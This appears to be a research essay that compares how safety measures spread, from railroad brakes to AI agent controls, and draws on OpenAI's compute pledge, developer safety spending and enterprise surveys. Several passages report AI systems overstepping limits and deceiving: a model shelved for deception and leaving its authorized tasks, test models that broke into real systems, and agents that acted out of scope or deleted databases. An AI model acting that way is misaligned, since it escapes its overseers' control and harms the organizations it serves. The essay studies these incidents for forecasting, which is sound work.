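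Employers pay for two-factor login, and they share the harm from stolen passwords with the customers whose data leaks. Okta says the pandemic and highly publicized attacks helped drive adoption. Pressure from insurers probably helped too. Much of the spending therefore seems to have followed visible attacks or demands from others, even though no general law required it.

Suppliers can also force adoption. In 2024, Okta began requiring two-factor login for its customers' administrators. Adoption among administrators rose from 91 percent in January 2024 to 100 percent by August 2025. Among all users, who faced no such requirement, it rose by about four points in a year.

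### Fitting new products and replacing old ones

The table puts the three histories side by side.

| | Train brakes and couplers | Stability control | Two-factor login |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 1869 (brake patent), 1873 (coupler patent) | Model year 1995 | 1980s |
| Harm recognized | By 1871 | Early 1990s | No clear date |
| Legal mandate | Passed 1893, in full effect 1900 | Issued 2007, nearly all new vehicles from September 2011 | No general law |
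| Half adoption | Brakes: about 1896 (interpolated) | New vehicles: about 2009. Registered vehicles: about 2015 | Okta's users: 2020 to 2023. UK businesses: not by late 2025 |
| Near-complete adoption | Brakes: by 1910. Couplers: about 1900, judging by the law | New vehicles: about 2012. Registered vehicles: 2034 (forecast) | Okta's administrators: 2025. All users: not yet |

The 2009 date for new vehicles is approximate and is inferred from two figures. Stability control was in 29 percent of new vehicles in model year 2006, and the law required most manufacturers to include it in at least 55 percent in model year 2009, though they could partly meet that requirement with credits for earlier vehicles.

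Stability control took about 20 years to reach half of the vehicles on the road. For the first 14 of those years, fewer than half of new vehicles had it, so the main delay was in fitting it to new vehicles. Going from half to 95 percent will take about another 19 years, and nearly all of that is the time owners take to replace old cars.

Even a safeguard fitted to every new car from the start would spread slowly. *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market* (2012) calculates that, at about 10 million new cars a year, replacing the 240 million on the road takes at least 24 years. In 2015 the Highway Loss Data Institute estimated that mandating newer safety features for model year 2016 would bring 95 percent adoption forward by at most six years.

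The railroad law worked faster because it covered railcars already in use. Railroads had to equip them or stop using them in interstate traffic, and the law was in full effect seven years after it passed. The stability control rule covered only new vehicles, and 16 years after NHTSA issued it, a fifth of registered vehicles still didn't offer the system. A forecaster should therefore check whether a mandate covers existing systems before estimating how quickly it will work.

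Employers can usually add two-factor login without replacing hardware, yet nearly a third of users at Okta's customers still lack it. Some old software can't support it, but cost, inconvenience and low priority can also delay a safeguard that is easy to install.

### The lag when use is growing

A forecaster can't apply the safeguard lags from these three histories directly to AI agents, because trains and cars were common long before their safeguards existed, while agents and their safeguards are spreading at the same time. When a technology is still growing, the share of it that has safeguards depends on both the lag and the rate of growth.

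Let U(t) be the number of agents in use at time t. If the number with a safeguard follows the same curve L years later, the share with the safeguard is

U(t − L)/U(t).

If use doubles every D years, this share equals 2^(−L/D). If use doubles every year and the lag is three years, the share is 2^(−3), or one eighth. The table shows an invented company whose use of agents doubles every year until year 3 and then stops growing.

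| Year | Agents in use | With the safeguard | Without it | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 125 | 875 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 250 | 1,750 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 500 | 3,500 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 25% |
| 5 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| 6 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 100% |

Through year 3, the company could announce that it was doubling the number of protected agents every year, while the number of unprotected agents doubled too. Coverage improves only when growth slows or the lag shortens. A one-year lag would give 50 percent coverage even while use was doubling.

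A forecaster can also estimate the lag from current coverage, using L = D × log₂(1/share), where D is the time agents take to double in number and share is the fraction of them that have the safeguard. If a company's agents double every six months and a quarter of them have activity logs, the lag is one year. This assumes that the number of agents with logs is following the same growth curve as the total number of agents, but later. If the company has stopped installing logs, the share will keep falling as it adds agents.

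But fast growth can help if every new agent comes with the safeguard. Suppose the company adopts this rule at year 0 and leaves its 875 unprotected agents as they are. Coverage reaches 56 percent after one year, 78 percent after two and 89 percent after three, because new agents soon outnumber old ones. A similar rule for cars covers only about 4 percent more of the fleet each year. The 875 old agents could still do serious harm if they have the widest access.

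### What could change the lag for AI agents

The lag could be much shorter for agents than for cars, because a software update can add a safeguard to an agent that a company already uses. This sometimes works for cars too. CollisionWeek reported in 2024 that a software upgrade had lowered the theft rate of Hyundai and Kia vehicles already sold.

Three suppliers account for most agent deployments, which also helps, because a default setting at each could reach most companies. Carmakers, also a small group, made automatic emergency braking standard on 78 percent of new model lines by 2023 under a voluntary commitment, up from 6 percent in 2015, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute. But default settings can't provide every safeguard. A supplier of AI models can record an agent's requests, for instance, but it usually doesn't know which customer records the agent should be allowed to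 see.

Official advice on AI has come early. ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026) notes that national bodies have jointly published guidance on AI agents and cyber security. But guidance is much weaker than a mandate, and railroads still needed a law more than 20 years after Sumner's proposal.

Agents can change quickly after deployment, which could lengthen the lag. A coupler fitted in 1893 did the same job in 1900, but a company may give an agent new tools and wider access within months. If the company's access controls don't cover the new tools, it has to redo part of the work of protecting the agent. Measured adoption of safeguards could then stay high while actual protection fell.

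Safeguards for AI agents have a shorter track record than stability control did when NHTSA required it. NHTSA had crash studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, and it estimated that stability control would prevent 34 percent of single-vehicle crashes in passenger cars. Most agent safeguards have no comparable evidence, so companies may delay adopting them or install ones that don't work.

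Even with that evidence, NHTSA had no practical test of how well stability control corrects a car that turns less than the driver intends. Developing one would have taken several more years, so NHTSA required the equipment needed for that function instead. Regulators of AI agents may face the same choice. They could require a monitoring system now, without a test of how well it detects harmful actions, but companies could then comply without becoming much safer.

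### Were these cases chosen because they were slow?

People write more about safeguards that arrived late than about those that came with the first product, so a forecaster who used only famous delays as a base rate would be too pessimistic. The comparison also leaves out safeguards that never spread, because they have no date at which they reached half adoption, and this omission biases the forecast toward optimism.

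Stability control was not unusually slow to spread for a car feature, judging by the Highway Loss Data Institute's data on a range of features. Side airbags took 15 years to become available on half of registered vehicles, five years less than stability control. Curve-adaptive headlights, which arrived in 2004, will probably be on only 16 percent by 2029. But the spread of all these features depends on how quickly people replace their cars, so they are weak evidence about software.

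Okta's administrators are a counterexample, because all of them were using two-factor login less than two years after Okta moved to require it. However, 91 percent already used it at the start, and Okta controlled the product they had to log in to. A forecaster could reasonably expect similar speed for a setting that an AI supplier can enforce itself, but not for a control that each company has to design around its own data.

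For a fairer sample, researchers could follow every safeguard on a list of recommendations, whether or not it spreads. For AI agents, they could measure the adoption of each control in the 2026 guidance every year, starting before anyone knows which ones will be adopted late.

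## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power to alignment research

Some safeguards for AI don't exist yet, so forecasters can't measure their adoption. The closest substitute is how much effort developers put into inventing them. In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Within a year, it disbanded the team leading the work. We can't tell from one case how well announcements predict safeguards in general, but this one gives forecasters a reason to check whether developers are following through before relying on their pledges.

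### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning AI systems much smarter than humans in *Introducing Superalignment*. "Compute" is the use of the specialized chips that train and run AI. The 20 percent applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the four years end in July 2027.

OpenAI's chief bet was a new Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. Access to chips therefore mattered more for this team than for most safety work. But OpenAI said it expected "many teams to contribute", so it never promised this team the full 20 percent.

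The pledge also gave no yearly schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said nobody had told the team how to calculate the amount. The pledge could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn it never received anything close to 20 percent. The team got a much smaller amount from the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

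Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the shortage had existed from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. If so, the team's compute budget depended more on his standing than on the public promise.

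The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. Closing the team didn't necessarily end its work. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI described the change as moving the researchers into its broader research arm. That could put safety work closer to the models it is meant to make safe, but it also makes the spending harder to count. According to a former researcher cited by Fortune (2024), nearly half of the staff working on long-term safety had left by August.

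### OpenAI's reply

In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing power it was giving to safety research. OpenAI replied that it still upheld the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company. Altman made the same point in a post reproduced by LatestLY (2024). The table compares the three statements.

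| | Announcement, July 2023 | Reply to senators, 2024 | Altman's post, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 20% | At least 20% | At least 20% |
| Of what | Compute secured by July 2023 | Compute secured by July 2023 | "The computing resources" |
| For what | Aligning AI much smarter than humans | AI safety across the company | Safety efforts across the company |
| Period | Four years | Several years | Not stated |

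The later statements cover more kinds of work than the 2023 pledge. In 2023, OpenAI said the Superalignment team's research was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts toward the 20 percent, OpenAI could meet part of the commitment with work it was already doing. News reports also left out that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. NDTV and The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* both described the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, which would be a far larger commitment.

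The former staff and OpenAI could both be right. OpenAI could have refused the team's requests while giving compute to other safety teams, or it could still be planning to provide most of the pledged compute before July 2027. Outsiders can't tell whether either is true, because OpenAI has not published how much compute it had secured in 2023, how much has since gone to safety, or which projects count. The insiders who disputed OpenAI's account spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares.

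A more useful promise would have specified an amount, a recipient and a date, such as "the Superalignment team will use at least 5 percent of our July 2023 compute by July 2024." By Kahn's account, the refused requests were an early sign that the team would fall short of any such target. As with PG&E's inspection budgets, what managers asked for and didn't get was more informative than the announced total, but outsiders learned of it only after the team had closed.

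### How a fixed promise shrinks

A fifth of the compute a company has secured by a fixed date becomes a smaller share of its total as it buys more chips. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a company that has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its total every year.

| Year of the pledge | Total compute | Share of total if safety gets 20 units a year | Share of total if safety gets 5 units a year |
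|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

Safety research gets 80 units over four years on the generous reading of the pledge and 20 on the stricter one. A fifth of all the compute the company used would have been 800 units, so people who remembered the pledge as "20 percent of compute" would expect 10 to 40 times as much as the company had to deliver. If total compute grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed 20 units falls to 20/gⁿ percent of the total after n years.

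The shrinking share matters because experiments on a company's newest models take more compute as those models grow. A fixed amount of compute therefore allows fewer experiments on each new model, much as the invented company's spending per agent fell while its security budget rose. Some alignment research may need only a fixed amount of compute, and for that work the shrinking share wouldn't matter much.

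### What developers disclose now

The closest recent figure is from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026. Research in which AI did the work used about 12 percent.

This 6 percent can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20 percent because it is a share of research compute in a single week, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. If research used half of a developer's compute, 6 percent of research compute would be 3 percent of the total. In the invented example, a pledge like OpenAI's comes to at most 0.7 percent of total compute by its fourth year. The real pledge's fourth year began in July 2026. The developer reporting 6 percent could therefore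 be giving safety a larger share of its compute than the one promising 20 percent.

Outsiders may at least become able to check Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as this one. If the evaluators also publish how they classify projects, forecasters could follow the share over time.

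Anthropic's other recent documents concern governance and goals more than spending ratios. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a trust that can elect most of the company's board. The first goal in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the company's reporting on its public benefit describes effort rather than results. The 69,800-word risk section makes up about 30 percent of the filing, but its length doesn't show what Anthropic spends on reducing those risks.

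A company recruiting safety researchers would also want its safety spending to look large, but it might prefer the spending to look affordable when it sells shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so each percentage point of them devoted to safety would be about $8 billion.

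Safety indexes, in which outside groups assess developers, can supply other evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, asked Anthropic about its whistleblowing policy and its monitoring of models after release. The answers are better evidence of which controls Anthropic has adopted than of what it spends. No AI developer appears to publish a regular, independently checked figure for safety spending, staff or compute under a definition that other developers share, so forecasters can't yet rank developers by what they spend on safety.

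### A third of research budgets

In the 2024 *Science* article *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, this target would grow with the budget.

An economic argument for such a target is that developers, like the underspending firm in the Gordon–Loeb examples, probably bear only part of the harm from their models. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) adds that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. A target that applied to all of them would reduce that pressure.

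But much safety work also improves the product. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its research on safety and on how models work internally has both public benefit and commercial value. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something dangerous and makes customers more willing to pay for it. The table shows how much the definition could matter for a hypothetical developer with a $1 billion research budget.

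| Work counted as safety | Spending | Running share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | $40 million | 4% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and behavior | $60 million | 10% |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $150 million | 25% |
| Protecting models from theft | $100 million | 35% |

Depending on the definition it used, the developer could report anything from 4 to 35 percent without changing what it does, and it would meet the target only under the broadest definition. If governments made the target compulsory, developers would have a strong reason to adopt that definition. The reported share might then become a poor predictor of safety, as hospital security purchases seem to have become where laws required them.

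A team that mostly needs skilled researchers could take a large share of salaries but a small share of compute, so Anthropic's 6 percent doesn't show how far the company is from spending a third of its research budget on safety.

### Delaying a release

A decision not to release a model is easier to observe than a budget, and it costs the developer sales. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The problems reportedly included more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

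Withholding the model is better evidence of control than the 2023 pledge was, because a company that ignored its test results would have released it. The decision also shows that OpenAI had trained a model that failed its tests. Outsiders don't know how close other models came to failing, or whether OpenAI has released models with similar results before. A developer might also cite safety when a model is disappointing in other ways, although admitting to deception would be unlikely to protect its reputation.

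Suppose a developer with effective release checks publicly shelves one model in 10 for safety reasons, and a developer without them shelves one in 50. A shelved model then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of effective checks. An ordinary release has a ratio of 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, so it is slight evidence against them. A forecaster should therefore raise the estimate for OpenAI after this decision but shouldn't lower it much for a rival that hasn't shelved anything.

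### Incidents during safety tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking abilities. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

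OpenAI's models were also involved in incidents. In a published letter, Representative Casar called OpenAI's answers about the incidents insufficient (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). He wrote that the answers revealed "improper sandboxing", meaning OpenAI had not properly isolated its models from outside systems. He also wrote that the company had not released the logs he asked for. Benton considers the worst OpenAI incident more severe than any of Anthropic's, but thinks the difference is partly due to luck.

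No one could have predicted these incidents from published spending figures. Anthropic released its 6 percent estimate on September 17, after disclosing all four of its own incidents. Even an earlier estimate would have been hard to use without comparable figures from other developers and a record of their incidents.

More safety spending could even have made such incidents more likely, because testing for dangerous abilities is itself safety work. Suppose one developer runs 10 hacking tests a year, each with a 2 percent chance of reaching a real system by mistake. Its chance of at least one incident that year is about 18 percent. A second developer spends more on safety, runs 100 tests and cuts the chance per test to 0.5 percent, but its chance of at least one incident is about 39 percent. The second developer may also learn more about what its models can do before customers get them.

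The count also depends on detection, as it does in company breach surveys. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company published another report in October on unintended actions by its models in tests and internal use. Such a report may reflect closer checking rather than worse behavior.

For this kind of incident, a forecaster would learn more from the share of tests in which someone other than the test's designer had confirmed that the model couldn't reach the internet. The number of tests would also help, because it measures exposure. Anthropic now reports on how well it can oversee and interrupt AI agents working on its own systems, which is closer to this kind of evidence than the share of compute it uses for safety.

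## Companies deploying AI agents in 2026: budgets, controls and incidents

Most companies that use AI agents don't train the underlying models, but they have to decide what each agent may do and how closely to watch it. More than a dozen surveys from late 2025 and 2026 asked security and technology leaders about their budgets for this work, controls, or incidents. Most of the surveys' sponsors sell security products or advice.

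### The share of security budgets that goes to agents

The 6 percent figure for agent risk comes from a February 2026 Arkose Labs survey of 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI at large organizations worldwide. In the same survey, 97 percent expected an AI agent to cause a material security or fraud incident within a year.

Arkose counted attacks by outsiders' agents as well as failures of a company's own agents. If the 6 percent covers both, less than 6 percent goes to protecting a company's own agents. But some spending on that protection may appear elsewhere in the budget. A tenth of the organizations didn't track agent risk separately, and Zeltser (2026) reports in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* that more than 300 security professionals most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had. For example, a company would probably count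 a login system that covers 5,000 employees and 200 agents as ordinary login spending.

The 97 percent is the share of leaders who expect an incident, not the probability of one. If each of the 300 leaders thought an incident was 60 percent likely, they could all say they expected one, and 40 percent of them would be wrong.

Surveys disagree about whether overall security budgets are growing. IANS interviewed 500 US security executives for its 2026 benchmark, and Muncaster reports that 55 percent had flat or falling budgets. AI was the most popular use for any additional money, named by 69 percent. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) puts growth at 7 to 12 percent a year, based on surveys of about 300 security chiefs in each of 2025 and 2026. The IANS growth figure is a median, so if BCG's figures are averages, a few large increases could explain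 part of the difference.

A rising AI budget may also have little to do with controlling agents. EY's *Cybersecurity leaders investing in AI and agentic defenses* (2026) surveyed 500 US security leaders in December 2025 and January 2026. Nine percent of organizations spent at least a quarter of their security budget on AI, and respondents expected that share to reach 48 percent in two years. EY asked about AI that defends the company, for example by detecting fraud.

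### Will spending keep up with the number of agents?

*Securing the agentic enterprise*, a March 2026 McKinsey article that draws on a survey of security buyers, projects that security budgets will grow about 2.5 percent a year for three years. Over that time, the share spent on "AI solutions" would rise from about 4 percent to 15 percent.

The projection is probably about controlling agents. McKinsey describes the accompanying chart as showing technology "purpose-built to manage AI agents", and the largest amounts go to access management, governance and data security. However, the article's wording could also include AI tools for defense.

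At 2.5 percent growth a year, the total budget will be about 1.08 times as large after three years (1.025³). If the share spent on agents at least triples in that time, spending on agents will rise at least 3.2-fold (3 × 1.08), or about 48 percent a year. If the share went from exactly 4 to 15 percent, spending would rise fourfold, or about 59 percent a year.

McKinsey's respondents expected agent adoption to double in three years, which is 26 percent a year. But the same article says companies expect the share of fully implemented agent systems to more than double within 12 months. Trout and colleagues estimated that AI usage grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. The table shows how spending per agent would change if the number of agents grew at each of these rates.

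| Growth in the number of agents | Agents after three years | Spending per agent if spending grows 3.2-fold | Spending per agent if spending grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles in three years | 2 times as many | Up 60% | Doubles |
| Doubles every year | 8 times as many | Down 60% | Down 50% |
| Grows 4.5-fold every year | 91 times as many | Down 96% | Down 96% |

Spending per agent would fall if the number of agents doubled in less than about 18 months, even on the higher spending estimate. Recent growth looks faster than that. DIGIT's *Half of firms report AI agent security incidents* (2026) describes a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the UK and US by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. The share of organizations with more than 150 agents rose from 7 percent in April 2026 to 16 percent in November. This figure counts organizations rather than agents, so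 a company that went from 140 to 160 agents affects it as much as one that went from 100 to 1,000.

Spending per agent will therefore probably fall. In Choi's model, however, it should rise as agents become more capable, unless companies limit the damage agents can do. Economies of scale could explain some of the fall. McKinsey also expects more security spending outside the security chief's budget, which these figures would not include.

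### Controls on paper and controls in use

The share of companies that report having controls over AI depends heavily on what the survey asks. In March 2026, the market research firm ETR (2026) reported that 20 percent of 517 security-focused technology leaders had no security controls specific to agents and only 3 percent had deployed them broadly, with the rest presumably somewhere in between. In the Arkose survey, 57 percent had no formal governance controls for agents. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) found that only 37 percent of security leaders had a formal AI policy, but almost all of EY's respondents said they had a governance framework for AI in cybersecurity.

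A policy can also differ from what staff do. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports on an August survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). Although 94 percent were at least somewhat confident that their agents had only the access they needed, only 33 percent set agents up with the minimum access. The respondents worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, according to Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*. Cequence sponsored the survey and sells protection for agents.

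Surveys also get very different answers about similar controls. The table compares EMA's results with Gravitee's November survey and a survey published in April by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Token Security, another security company, commissioned the April survey, which the alliance describes in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026).

| Control | EMA | Another survey |
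|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for every agent | 55% require and enforce it | 17% (Gravitee) |
| Reconstructing an agent's past actions | Up to 54% can do so easily for the past 30 days | About 13% can do so comprehensively from 30 days earlier (Gravitee) |
| Stopping an agent quickly | 32% can detect and contain an action within minutes | 6% can revoke access within an hour (Gravitee) |
| Knowing which agents exist | Up to 53% have a reliable inventory | At most 18% have no unknown agents (Cloud Security Alliance) |

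Differences in wording explain some of this. A company could contain one bad action within minutes by blocking a payment, yet need hours to find and cancel all of the agent's access. But the two questions about separate identities are nearly the same, and the answers differ by a factor of three. None of these percentages is a reliable base rate for forecasting control adoption.

Repeating the same survey should be more informative. Gravitee's respondents said they monitored and secured 56 percent of their agents in April and 57 percent in November. At those rates, a company that grew from 100 agents to 200 would go from 44 unmonitored agents to 86. If the number of agents doubles every year, the lag formula for older safeguards would put monitoring with 57 percent coverage about ten months behind.

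The size of the increase is uncertain because two sources report an earlier Gravitee figure differently. In a release about its first 2026 survey, Gravitee (2026) said that 47 percent of agents were *not* monitored and secured, while Quinn reported in *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of 'Going Rogue'* that 47 percent *were*. Both give a total of 3 million agents and about 1.5 million without oversight. Gravitee's phrase "more than 1.5 million" fits Quinn's version better, since 53 percent of 3 million is 1.59 million. Depending on which version is correct, monitoring rose by either 4 or 10 percentage points during the year.

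### Missing access controls among companies with AI breaches

IBM's annual breach study seems to offer stronger evidence that controls matter. In IBM (2025), 13 percent of the organizations studied had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those lacked access controls for AI. Joos (2026) reports that the share of breached organizations lacking these controls was 92 percent in the 2026 study.

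These percentages need a comparison group, because access controls might be just as rare at companies without AI breaches. ASIS's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* provides a rough one, reporting that 40 percent of all organizations in the 2026 study used access controls on AI models and data. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the 60 percent without controls had 92 percent of the AI-related breaches, while the 40 percent with controls had 8 percent. An organization without controls would then be nearly eight times as likely to have had an AI-related breach as one with them (92/60 divided by 8/40).

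That ratio is probably too high, because an organization with weak controls could belong to both the 92 percent that lacked *proper* controls and the 40 percent that used *any* controls. If half of the organizations with controls had inadequate ones, the ratio would fall to about three (92/80 divided by 8/20). A breach also makes it easier to see that a control was inadequate. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), all 602 organizations had suffered a data breach of some kind, so the ratio might be different among companies in general.

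### Controls from the May 2026 guidance that forecasters could count

The surveys would be easier to compare if they used a shared list of controls, which government guidance could provide. On May 1, 2026, cyber agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls the 30-page document the first cybersecurity guidance from these countries specifically about AI agents.

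According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance* (2026), two of the main recommendations in the joint guidance are that organizations never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and that they use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The law firm A&O Shearman adds that organizations should build in security controls from the start and expand gradually from lower-risk tasks. The firm also lists reduced accountability among the risks the guidance covers.

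The table lists something a forecaster could count for each of these points, along with the closest available survey figure. One figure comes from a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, with 445 responses from September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security for AI, commissioned the survey, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

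| Advice or risk | What to count | Closest survey figure |
|---|---|---|
| No broad or unrestricted access | Share of agents with only the access they need | 33% of organizations give agents minimum access (EMA) |
| Low-risk tasks only | Share of agents that can change sensitive or critical systems | 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but review riskier actions (The Paypers, on the Token Security survey) |
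| Controls from the start | Share of agents with security approval before launch | About 14% have full approval for new agents (Quinn) |
| Gradual expansion | Share of access increases that followed a review | None |
| Reduced accountability | Share of agents with a named owner | 15% have owners for more than three-quarters of their agents (Cloud Security Alliance, on the Zenity survey) |

The survey figures count organizations, whereas the counts in the middle column would measure how much of each company's exposure the control covers.

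Companies could still meet some of these measures on paper, for example if a manager classified a task as low-risk to avoid a review. What a control does when an agent breaks a rule also matters. In the Token Security survey, 38 percent of respondents required human approval when an agent exceeded its scope, and only 11 percent blocked the action automatically. Twenty-four percent required a log entry, which helps investigators afterward but doesn't stop the action.

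The guidance might not stay voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) tells organizations to expect more compliance requirements and to keep records of how they reduce risk. If customers or regulators ask for those records, forecasters could get better data on controls, but companies would also have more reason to adopt controls just for appearances.

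### Why incident figures range from 13 to 95 percent

The highest figure comes from Trellix, another security company: 95 percent of 600 security chiefs linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year, according to *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026). *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) reports a similarly high figure from the software company ServiceNow. The table compares these figures with those from the other surveys.

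| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, July 2025 | 600 organizations with a recent data breach | A breach of an AI model or application | 13% |
| EMA, August 2026 | 202 leaders at organizations with 1,000 or more employees | An agent's out-of-scope action with measurable impact | 29% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity, April 2026 | 445 responses | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
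| Gravitee, November 2026 | 900 UK and US technology leaders | An agent-related security or privacy incident | 52% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security, April 2026 | Enterprises | An agent-related incident | 65% |
| EMA, August 2026 | As above | Any out-of-scope action by an agent, including near misses | 65% |
| Gravitee, early 2026 | 750 UK and US technology leaders | An experienced or suspected agent-related incident | 88% |
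| ServiceNow, October 2026 | UK cybersecurity leaders | An agent-related security incident | 88% |
| Trellix, October 2026 | 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees | An insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system | 95% |

EMA's two rows show how much the incident rate depends on severity. TechInformed divides the 65 percent of respondents into 29 percent with a measurable impact and 36 percent with a near miss. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports the 29 percent as a share of the 65 percent, which would mean that only 19 percent of all respondents suffered harm. That seems to be a mistake, because 29 and 36 add up to 65.

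Trellix's 95 percent figure covers any link to any autonomous system, and Pogorelec points out that it doesn't show how many incidents were serious. On average, companies with insider incidents attributed 28 percent of them to AI or autonomous systems and the rest to people.

Incident rates can also vary widely between surveys just because the companies surveyed run different numbers of agents, even if every agent is equally safe. If each agent independently has a 1 percent chance of causing an incident in a year, a company with 10 agents has about a 10 percent chance of at least one incident, a company with 100 has a 63 percent chance, and a company with 300 has a 95 percent chance.

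Exposure may also explain why, in Gravitee's November survey, financial companies had comparatively strong controls but the highest incident rate, at 66 percent.

Poor records add further uncertainty. In the Arkose survey, only 26 percent of leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent had been involved in an incident. The rest might miss some agent incidents and wrongly blame agents for others. Gravitee's November results also appear inconsistent, since 58 percent of respondents said they had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident, but only 52 percent reported an agent-related incident. Some may have cut off agents as a precaution during unrelated incidents, or the two questions may have gone to different groups.

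Survey sponsors that sell security products have a reason to use broad definitions, but this doesn't explain all of the variation. The Cloud Security Alliance published figures of 47 and 65 percent five days apart, and a security company paid for each survey. EMA's 29 percent is the most useful starting point for forecasting harm because its definition requires an actual effect. With 202 respondents, its margin of error is about 6 percentage points if the companies were sampled randomly.

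### Where the 88 percent figure comes from

The claim that 88 percent of companies have had an AI agent security incident comes from Gravitee's first survey. Its release says that 88 percent had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past twelve months. Its examples include agents that exposed confidential data, deleted databases without permission, or acted on outdated information.

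Others then repeated the figure with altered or missing details. By February 26, 2026, Intelligibberish's *The Agentic AI Security Crisis* (2026), an article about a Cisco report, had used it without naming Gravitee, so readers could easily mistake it for Cisco's finding. A VentureBeat article excerpted by OODA Loop credits Gravitee but omits "suspected" and gives the sample as 919 executives and practitioners instead of 750 technology leaders.

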